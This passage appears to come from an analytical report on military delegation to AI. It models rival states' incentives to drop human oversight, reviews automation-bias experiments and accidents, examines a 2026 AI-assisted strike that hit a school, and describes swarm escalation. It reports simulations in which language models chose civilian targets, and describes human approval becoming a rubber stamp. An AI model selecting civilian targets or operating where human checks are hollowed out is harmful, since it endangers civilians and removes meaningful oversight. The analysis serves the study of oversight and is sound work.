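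| Both delegate | −c | −2 | −4 | −6 |

**Accidents reduce a state's payoff by 2.** If a state expects its rival to keep oversight, it gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping oversight, so it delegates. If it expects the rival to delegate, it gets −2 by delegating and −5 by keeping oversight, so it still delegates. Both states end up with −2, although both would have had 0 if they had kept oversight. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise would not solve it, and the states would need an enforceable agreement, because each does better by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

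**The loss from accidents is 4.** A state that delegates alone now gets −1, so neither state wants to go first. But a state whose rival has delegated loses 5 if it keeps oversight and only 4 if it also delegates. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either both states keep oversight, which both prefer, or both delegate.

Which of the two they reach depends on trust. If p is the probability that the rival delegates, delegating has an average payoff of g(1 − p) − c and keeping oversight has one of −lp. Delegating has the higher average payoff once p exceeds (c − g)/(l − g), which is 50 percent here. If engineers make the machines safer and c falls to 3.2, the threshold drops to 10 percent. Safer machines would do less harm in each accident-prone year, but a much weaker suspicion would then be enough to lead both sides to delegate.

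If accidents lower a state's payoff by 6, the state does better by keeping oversight whatever its rival does, because its own accidents would hurt it more than the rival's advantage. In this case, the answer to Work's question is to keep oversight even if a competitor fields Terminators.

Schelling's numerical example has the structure of the middle case. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. He then supposed that each side might attack irrationally or by mistake, and that both sides knew the probability. He wanted to find out whether fears about the other side's fears would build on each other and raise the danger.

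When both players calculate, a small risk of attack does not feed on itself and grow. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking in error, restraint is still the best choice for both, and neither faces more than that original 20 percent risk. Once one side's chance passes 50 percent, the other side should strike first. The first side knows this, so both attack. In the middle case of the delegation game, a government that puts the chance of its rival delegating at 45 percent keeps humans making the decisions, but at 55 percent it delegates them to AI. A rival that knows about the higher estimate then delegates too. A modest revision in an intelligence assessment could therefore change the policy of both states.

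Schelling did find a step-by-step increase when he added an imperfect warning system. A side that feels more threatened demands less evidence before it responds, which makes a false alarm more likely. The other side then has more to fear and demands less evidence too. Delegation could spread in a similar way because it comes in degrees, so neither government would face a single choice like the one in the table. A navy that worries about a rival's automatic fire might let its own ships use automatic modes against more kinds of target and in more waters, and the rival might do the same.

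### What the game leaves out

A machine that fires by mistake may well hit the rival's forces, but the table counts only the harm to the state that delegated. Suppose each delegating state's accidents also make its rival lose 3. When c = 2, each side now loses 5 instead of 2 if both delegate, as much as a lone holdout lost before. Each still delegates, because restraining its own machines would not reduce the harm from the rival's. The threshold in the middle case stays at one half for the same reason. Each government ignores the harm its accidents do to the other, and it may also ignore the harm to civilians and neutral countries.

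The game also assumes that an accident does the same harm whether one side has delegated or both have. If two automated forces react badly to each other, mutual delegation could be far more dangerous. If accidents take 2 from the payoff of a state that delegates alone and 6 from each state's payoff when both do, each state wants to delegate only if the other does not. They would then be playing chicken, in which each tries to commit itself first and force the other to hold back. The same happens if a state gains more from being ahead than it loses from being behind, for example with g = 5, l = 3 and c = 4. The middle case, in which trust can solve the problem, therefore depends on states fearing falling behind more than they value getting ahead.

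Governments must also act on their beliefs about the machines, which may be wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three periods in how users trust a technology. Early on, they tend to trust it too much. After disappointments, they trust it less than it by then deserves, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. He calls the model notional and notes that not every technology goes through hype.

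If both governments are overconfident and believe that accidents cost 2 when they actually cost 6, both delegate and each loses 6, the worst result in the table. Excessive distrust can be useful. If both believe that accidents cost 6 when they cost 2, both keep oversight and get 0, instead of the −2 they would get if they knew the truth. But if only one government distrusts its machines, it loses 5 to the other. Horowitz makes a related point about missile warning, where a little too much doubt about a good algorithm could protect against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against better evidence.

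A state plays this game separately for each kind of decision, because the gain from speed varies so much between them. The same government could sensibly delegate the firing of its close-in guns whatever its rival does, worry about the rival when it sets the rules for drone swarms, and refuse to delegate the direction of a campaign.

### Why neither side can see the other's choice

In the middle case, each state would keep oversight if it were confident that the other did. Altmann and Sauer explain that this confidence is hard to get because autonomy is mostly a matter of software. A remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, and the difference between them might be a checkbox on a screen. No state would let a rival inspect the code that runs its weapons, and even after an inspection the owner could change the software back within minutes.

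An Aegis destroyer looks the same whether its missiles wait for an officer or fire by themselves, and its crew can switch from one to the other in seconds. A rival that watched the ship's peacetime habits for months would learn very little about how it would fight on the first day of a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue more broadly that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that even researchers measure its capabilities imprecisely.

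A state may want its rival to believe that it has delegated, but it can't prove this any more than it can prove that its people are still in charge. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a thought experiment by Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the American ships in the blockade carry autonomous weapons programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow had believed this, the choice between war and peace would have rested with the Soviet captains, but Moscow might have taken the American announcement for a bluff.

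A planner who cannot observe the rival may prepare for the worst, which in the game means assuming the rival is certain to delegate. This assumption does not change the outcome when the loss from accidents is 2 or 6. When the loss is 4, both states delegate and lose 4 each, even if each would have kept oversight as long as the other did. Altmann and Sauer thought in 2017 that autonomous weapons could bring back such worst-case thinking between Russia and NATO. As an example, they mention that Russia was reportedly alarmed when Americans merely suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence.

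The ease of switching modes is also a reason to wait, since a state that can turn on autonomy in seconds does not need to do so in peacetime. It can write and test the software, keep its people in place, and see what the rival does. By waiting, it risks losing only what the rival can destroy before autonomy is on. That might be little in a long war, but it could be most of a fleet if the opening salvo decides the battle. If both states hedge like this, both will keep human oversight in peacetime but stand ready to drop it, and in a crisis each will look for signs that the other already has.

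Schelling, who studied this problem in the case of surprise attack, argued that a state can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to launch one, because its rival then has less reason to strike first. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business. For delegation, the equivalent would be for a state to limit its own machines in a way its rival could see, which requires some way to verify what the software does.

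### Whether it helps to know more about the rival

A well-known model of AI races seems to suggest that rivals are better off with less information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

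A team can therefore win either by being good or by taking risks, and risk-taking counts for more when μ is small. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
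| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on lower safety. When all teams' strengths are public, the leading team cuts its safety if the runner-up is close behind and keeps it high if its lead is large. The last row shows that when enmity is lower, making strengths public can still be safer than each team knowing only its own, because a weak team no longer has to guess how strong its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control what the teams know.

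Their result concerns what teams learn about each other's capability, so it does not mean that a military should hide how much oversight it keeps. The states in the delegation game need to know whether the rival still requires a person's approval. In the middle case, reliable news that it does would allow both states to keep oversight. When the loss from accidents is 2, the news would not help, since each state delegates anyway.

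A single intelligence report might say both that a rival's drone swarms are nearly as good as one's own, which adds to the pressure, and that the rival's officers approve every strike, which reduces it. A government that suppressed the whole report for fear of a race would lose the reassuring part too. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The EA Forum's wiki entry *AI race* adds that the model could do harm if people hear that ignorance is safer and adopt a culture of secrecy.

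### What the rivals are known to have delegated

There is much more public evidence from 2025 and 2026 about how fast the great powers want to field AI than about what they let it decide. The American strategy of January 2026, for example, treats the adoption of AI as a race in which the side that learns and fields fastest wins, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*. One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is meant to bring AI agents into battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying it out. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, has summed up the approach as "accelerate like hell", a phrase he credits to Elon Musk, the Lowy Institute reports.

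None of this is delegation by itself, since an agent that supports a decision may have no authority to act on it. But Scharre told 80,000 Hours that official American policy does not require people in the loop, although senior officers often say they want them there. A Chinese planner who reads these statements would see a military that talks about human control but is in a great hurry and has no general rule that a person must approve each shot, and could prepare for the worst as easily as an American planner could.

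The Foreign Policy Research Institute says China's military expects faster "kill chains", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, to be a defining feature of future war. It cites CSET's analysis of 2,857 contract notices for AI-related PLA work from January 2023 to December 2024. In those notices, state-owned companies and defence research institutes are at the centre of the effort, and a growing number of less traditional suppliers are involved. A computer can speed up an engagement while an officer still decides whether to fire, as on Aegis ships, so neither the purchases nor a faster kill chain would show that commanders let machines fire without approval.

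China has also publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists it with the United States, Britain and France as states that have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control those weapons. Neither statement covers conventional missiles or drones. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to such assurances. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though a country could stay out of that race and still automate its air defences, or join it without automating them.

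Russia gives more grounds for suspicion. Horowitz does not name it among the states that made the nuclear commitment. He discusses Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear payload that Vladimir Putin described in 2018, but notes disputes over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Russia has also used the V2U drone in Ukraine. If CSIS is right that the drone is fully autonomous, Russia has delegated some choices of target, but jamming alone would be a sufficient reason to do so.

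Work's remark about a competitor more willing to delegate is often read as being about autocracies, and Horowitz offers an argument for that reading. Autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers, who might turn their weapons on the regime. Robots would let a small group of loyalists run large units from a central command post. But people still operate the robots in that example, and a leader can want fewer people to control weapons without deciding to give control to software. Kania saw the same ambiguity in the PLA's habit of centralising authority.

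The published accounts above document ambitions, purchases and a few weapons. Showing that a rival has dropped human control would require other evidence, such as commanders' orders on using weapons, records of exercises in which machines fired without approval, or software from captured weapons. Intelligence services may have some of this. The published accounts also look at China and Russia from outside, so they offer little on how planners in Beijing and Moscow judge American delegation to AI. That makes them weak evidence of reciprocal fear in Schelling's sense, which requires both sides to be afraid.

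### Whether armed forces would refuse

Horowitz objects to predictions of a rush to delegate, which tend to assume that militaries will accept machines they have good reason to distrust. He argues that militaries want their systems to work, and that a weapon with large safety flaws by definition does not. Commanders like full control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and political leaders avoid arrangements that would limit their choices in a crisis. American officials already struggle to validate AI for critical systems, which slows its adoption. Altmann and Sauer are much more worried than Horowitz, but they agree that militaries have an incentive to keep people in the chain of decision, because autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops faster than anyone could intervene.

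Historically, soldiers seem to have been slow to trust new machines. Horowitz cites a survey from almost a decade ago in which troops who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Such caution can also hurt an army. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading and repeating rifles available, and their army probably fought worse as a result.

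In the terms of the game, Horowitz argues that c is larger than l for many decisions, which is the case where neither side delegates. He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where an accident could kill millions of people. The objection is weaker for conventional weapons, since an accident may destroy one aircraft or one ship. Several militaries have kept automatic modes in their air defences for decades, even after the Patriot accidents of 2003.

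Competition can also lead a government to delegate even when the machines have become no safer. Suppose that accidents would mean a loss of 6, and a government raises its estimate of the loss from falling behind from 5 to 7. Before, it would have kept oversight whatever its rival did. Now it delegates if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to delegate. If both governments delegate, each loses 6. The officers may be as reluctant as before, but they do not make the final decision. Horowitz foresees conflicts between militaries that hesitate to adopt unproven technology and states that want to speed up because they expect wars at machine speed. For nuclear forces, he expects more restraint from states that are confident in their second-strike capability.

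The American strategy of 2026 shows how political leaders can weaken the checks that the objection relies on. It calls for a "wartime approach" to obstacles in testing, certification and contracting, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Foreign Policy Research Institute broadly welcomes the strategy but recommends that the Pentagon pair each waiver with continuous evaluation. Waiving a test does not itself remove human control, but it raises the chance that a weapon still has undiscovered faults when a commander later considers letting it fire by itself. The hurry that increases the fear of falling behind can therefore also increase the harm from accidents.

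Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it despite serious reliability problems. If the technology improves quickly, accidents become rarer, and if it improves slowly, militaries probably won't deploy it. Nobody has measured how much a side loses by falling behind, or how much harm accidents do, in a war between two modern automated forces. Scharre expects militaries to be guided in the end by what works on the battlefield, but they rarely learn what works until they fight.

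## What human approval amounts to under time pressure

An armed force can require a person to approve every strike and still leave that person little to decide. People can check a machine's recommendation only if they have both time to examine the case and evidence from another source. A force in a hurry can cut both without changing the approval rule, and in most cases the outcome then depends on the machine.

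### How approval becomes routine

Militaries use the term decision support system for software that helps people choose. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to help staff find and choose targets. Such a system can influence a strike without the authority to carry it out.

The software first selects what people see. In CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella recall that the US Air Force was already worried in 2010 about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Sorting software spares analysts from watching all the footage, but they will rarely look at what the software leaves out. The software then ranks what remains. If the staff have time for only the first 200 entries on a list of 500, the ranking determines which 300 nobody examines.

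Some systems also recommend what to do. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes software that gathers and displays battlefield data from software that proposes courses of action, and argues that the second kind reshapes the choice. An example of the second kind is Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operation plans and orders with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its design keeps a person in the loop, but that person starts from a draft. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, uses the term "triage trap" for a process in which software has already determined which options a commander sees.

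Each of these steps can help a busy staff, but reviewers may end up checking the machine's recommendations against the same sources it used. Suppose the machine relies on a database that wrongly lists 20 of 1,000 sites as military. An analyst who studies fresh photographs and catches nine errors in ten would miss 2 of the errors. If the analyst instead compares the recommendations with the same database, they would miss all 20, however long they take, because the database contains the same errors.

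Experience can also make reviewers less careful. Someone who has checked several hundred recommendations and found them all sound has learned that checking rarely changes anything. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

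A better machine can therefore let more errors through. The number of wrong targets that get past review is

errors that remain = targets × machine's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

If a machine proposes 1,000 targets, 2 percent of them wrong, and human reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, 2 wrong targets are approved. If engineers halve the machine's error rate, but reviewers come to trust it and miss half of its errors, 5 are approved. These rates are illustrative, and a large enough improvement in the machine would outweigh the reviewers' loss of vigilance.

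### Minutes per target

The time available for each review depends on the number of reviewers and the number of targets. A day has 1,440 minutes, so

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ targets a day

| Reviewers on duty at all hours | Minutes per target at 100 targets a day | Minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 144 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 288 | 28.8 |
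| 84 | 1,210 | 121 |

At 1,000 targets a day, 20 reviewers have almost half an hour for each target, while a single commander who must approve them all has 1.4 minutes. Adding reviewers is therefore an alternative to delegation, but it requires many trained people. Giving each target two hours takes 84 reviewers on duty at all hours, or 168 on twelve-hour shifts, not counting cover for illness and leave. They all need security clearances and training in imagery or law. Adding reviewers also doesn't give the commander more time per target, unless several officers share the authority to approve.

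Militaries have been using fewer people for targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Jones and Kinsella describe this in CNA as cutting a team of 2,000 to 20, but the figures compare two organisations some twenty years apart. For the same number of targets, human time per target would fall by 99 percent. Whether anything valuable is lost depends on how much of that time people had spent examining evidence rather than copying coordinates between systems.

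Accepting weak evidence also lowers the standard for approval, and a commander who does so can approve bad targets however long the review lasts. Early reports on Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

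### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Meanwhile, Iran Air Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, almost half an hour late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable of commercial flights and missed it. Another read a military transponder code, and the crew began to treat the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer their radio warnings. At 10:24 the ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

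Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crew members told Rogers that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The military code an operator picked up probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to that spot. Fogarty concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and that stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

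According to Fogarty's findings, Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude, speed and code correctly but gave the captain no verdict that it was an airliner. The large screens in front of him did not even show altitude, so a sailor had to read it from a smaller display and call it out. Kahn and colleagues' account goes further than these findings. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this, and they cite the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment.

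The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, who was not fighting gunboats at the time, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. A correct judgment was therefore possible within those minutes, but the Vincennes crew had to make it during a battle, with the decisive number on a small screen.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot air defence crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the jet's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications with its headquarters, where staff had a wider picture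 of the air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought they were about to be hit, and if the classification had been right, waiting could have killed them.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, not fired, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched. The people in charge had not understood that making the launchers ready would remove the last human step before launch.

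In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, and that crews had learned to trust the software. But Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the alarms would then have been friendly aircraft, even though the software classified 99.99 percent of sorties correctly.

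The Vincennes and Patriot crews both needed a second source that did not share the first one's error, such as a clear altitude display on the ship or a link to headquarters for the battery, and enough time to consult it. Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have saved the Tornado.

### Experiments on machine advice

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how readily people accept wrong advice from a machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), 80 students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer aid that prompted them to respond. They knew the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent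 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The students had several tasks to do at once, but the researchers did not vary the time available, so the results do not show how much worse people do when hurried. The students were also not professionals, and mistakes with the gauges put no one's life at risk.

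Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) moved the question to a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They then received a suggestion from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI leaned slightly toward distrusting it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge.

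Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample aged 25 or younger. After five practice rounds, everyone classified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. The comparison group switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, but the advice was correct in many of those trials. When the advice was wrong, the model-estimated rates were 18.2 percent and 8.3 percent.

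The cadets also paid more attention to quality than the public did. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. This is encouraging evidence that officers need not follow software blindly, but the study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which the public gained exposure to AI.

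The study also reports that 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's showed algorithm aversion, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. These figures look too high. The 516 cadet trials in the analysis are about as many as all the easier trials in which cadets received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

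Only the aircraft experiments varied time pressure, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds. But the trials with the shorter limit also used pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so nobody can separate the effect of haste from that of poor evidence. Both limits are far shorter than the half hour a targeting analyst has, and ten trials are too few to show what happens after several hundred correct recommendations. An experiment on the central question would give trained officers the same cases with limits of 2, 10 and 30 minutes per case, run over whole shifts, and count how many planted errors they catch.

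### Maven and the strikes on Iran

Such a system was used on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CNA quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI tools could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds. He also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

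The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives a more detailed account from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs and was used between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review. Staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The article in War on the Rocks adds that the system ran Anthropic's Claude model and helped generate and prioritise targets.

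The same article divides a day by 1,000 strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision, the same figure as the single commander's 1.4 minutes. This measures the pace of the strikes, not how long anyone spent on a decision, because staff can review the targets for an opening attack beforehand. With ten days to prepare, 20 reviewers on duty at all hours would have had 288 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, but they did not say by how much.

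Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab that day, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

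Accounts of the imagery are inconsistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a *New York Times* report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images which did not show the school. Such images would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there, so either the images were older or somebody failed to recognise a school in them.

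The officials said that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Both statements can be true, because software can work as intended while its users wrongly believe it checks for such faults. Each person in the chain may then assume that the check has already happened.

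The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. One person working twelve hours a day for ten days would have had about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while ten people would have had 72. The officials did not know whether such a review would have exposed the error. But the military was cutting independent reviewers while it increased the number of targets, and both changes reduced the time they had to review each target.

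The public evidence about AI's part in the strike comes mainly from anonymous officials. It supports the claims that Maven processed the site under the wrong classification, that the site became a recommended target for the first day, and that investigators blamed overreliance on AI among several other failures. As The New Indian Express points out, it does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. It also does not show how Maven ranked the site, what the approving officer saw, or how long that officer took.

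An outdated database can also mislead people who work without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had located the wrong building, and the databases meant to protect embassies still held the old address. Investigators couldn't say how many deaths the haste at Minab had caused unless they showed that reviewers with more time would have looked at newer images or found the analyst's note.

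The Pentagon plans to withhold its report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although officials say the investigation is still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release it. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

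### Whether AI can improve the review

Supporters of decision support argue that people decide badly without it. Drinkall quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defence, as saying that AI could improve the quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions as well as their speed. The Vincennes case supports this view, since software that displayed "climbing, civilian code" beside the aircraft's symbol might have corrected the crew's mistake.

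Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. About twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat, where it would have to infer whether a child by the road is playing or planting a bomb.

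Critics answer that commanders will use the time they save to pursue more targets. Jones and Kinsella warn in CNA that people are coming to play a passive role, "reviewing and rubber-stamping the work of AI". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The AI's advice may also be poor. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, and all three models chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These were general-purpose models, now out of date, in an invented conflict, so the results are weak evidence about Maven. But the gap between the models suggests that a military's choice of model affects how much risk civilians face.

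The two sides could agree on much of this, because the same software can serve either purpose. A commander can use an hour that Maven saves to examine a doubtful target or to add more targets. Kahn and colleagues note that even well-trained officers will make mistakes if they follow procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. The commanders who wrote those procedures would then be at fault.

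The War on the Rocks article argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. Allied governments would first agree which judgments must remain human. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike on a commander might still wreck secret ceasefire talks, and according to the article, no algorithm could settle such a choice. Under the proposal, AI would act as a permanent "red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria.

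A red team could reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that 20 reviewers with 28.8 minutes per target catch half of them, leaving 10. A red team that flags 80 percent of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the sound ones would flag 65 in total. If the reviewers checked only those, they could spend more than seven hours on each. If they caught every error among them, only 4 wrong targets would remain.

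The gain depends on where the red team gets its evidence. If it uses the same outdated database and flags only a tenth of the wrong targets, 18 remain, which is worse than the ordinary review. Nobody would have looked closely at the unflagged targets, so the commander has in effect delegated the check on those to the machine. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot tell how much it helps without a count of the errors it missed.

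The redesign proposal concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. A commander who wants people to examine every target can also let the review set the pace. With 20 reviewers on duty at all times and two hours for each target, the force could approve 240 targets a day. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take more than four days, so a government that wants to strike them all in the first 24 hours would have to start the review days in advance.

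## How two automated forces could escalate before anyone intervenes

A commander who thinks a review of targets is too hurried can postpone the strike. Postponing is riskier when two automated forces face each other at close range, because a force that waits may lose its weapons first. The two forces could then escalate into the flash war that Scharre fears. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks that analysts commonly expect from military AI. The danger depends on both how fast the systems act and the rules by which they respond, and it is easy to blame speed for escalation that the rules cause.

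### Two swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two governments think war could break out and have placed swarms of armed drones close together. An attack at that distance would leave a person no time to respond. Each side's software therefore has to dodge or shoot back within a split second of detecting signs of an attack, because a swarm that delays until an attack is certain may be destroyed before it can fire.

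A false cue could then start the fighting. Suppose sunlight glints off a drone in the northern swarm, and the southern swarm's software classifies the glint as a rocket flame. The southern drones scatter and fire at the supposed attacker. The northern swarm had not fired, but its sensors now detect real shots, and its software returns fire. The southern swarm detects this fire, which fits its mistaken classification, and fires again. From then on, the sensors on both sides are correct, because both swarms really are under attack. An officer checking the data a minute later would have to go back to the first half-second to find the error.

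A malfunction or a sudden manoeuvre could have the same effect as the glint. Strategists distinguish accidental escalation, which begins with an event that nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation. The example contains both, since the glint was an accident and the shots followed rules that each military had approved as self-defence.

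Neither military could have tested for this beforehand, because each can run its swarm against a simulated enemy but not against the real enemy's secret software. The two swarms would therefore interact for the first time during the crisis. Altmann and Sauer conclude that this interaction would be unpredictable and could turn a crisis into a war or escalate a war already under way.

An unpredictable exchange can also subside. Altmann and Sauer accept that swarms may not always lead to escalation, and that the mechanism they describe does not apply when only one side has autonomous weapons.

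### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. Let an exchange be one attack and the reply to it, and suppose that each exchange multiplies the intensity of the fighting, measured for example in shots, by a factor k. After n exchanges,

intensity = starting intensity × kⁿ

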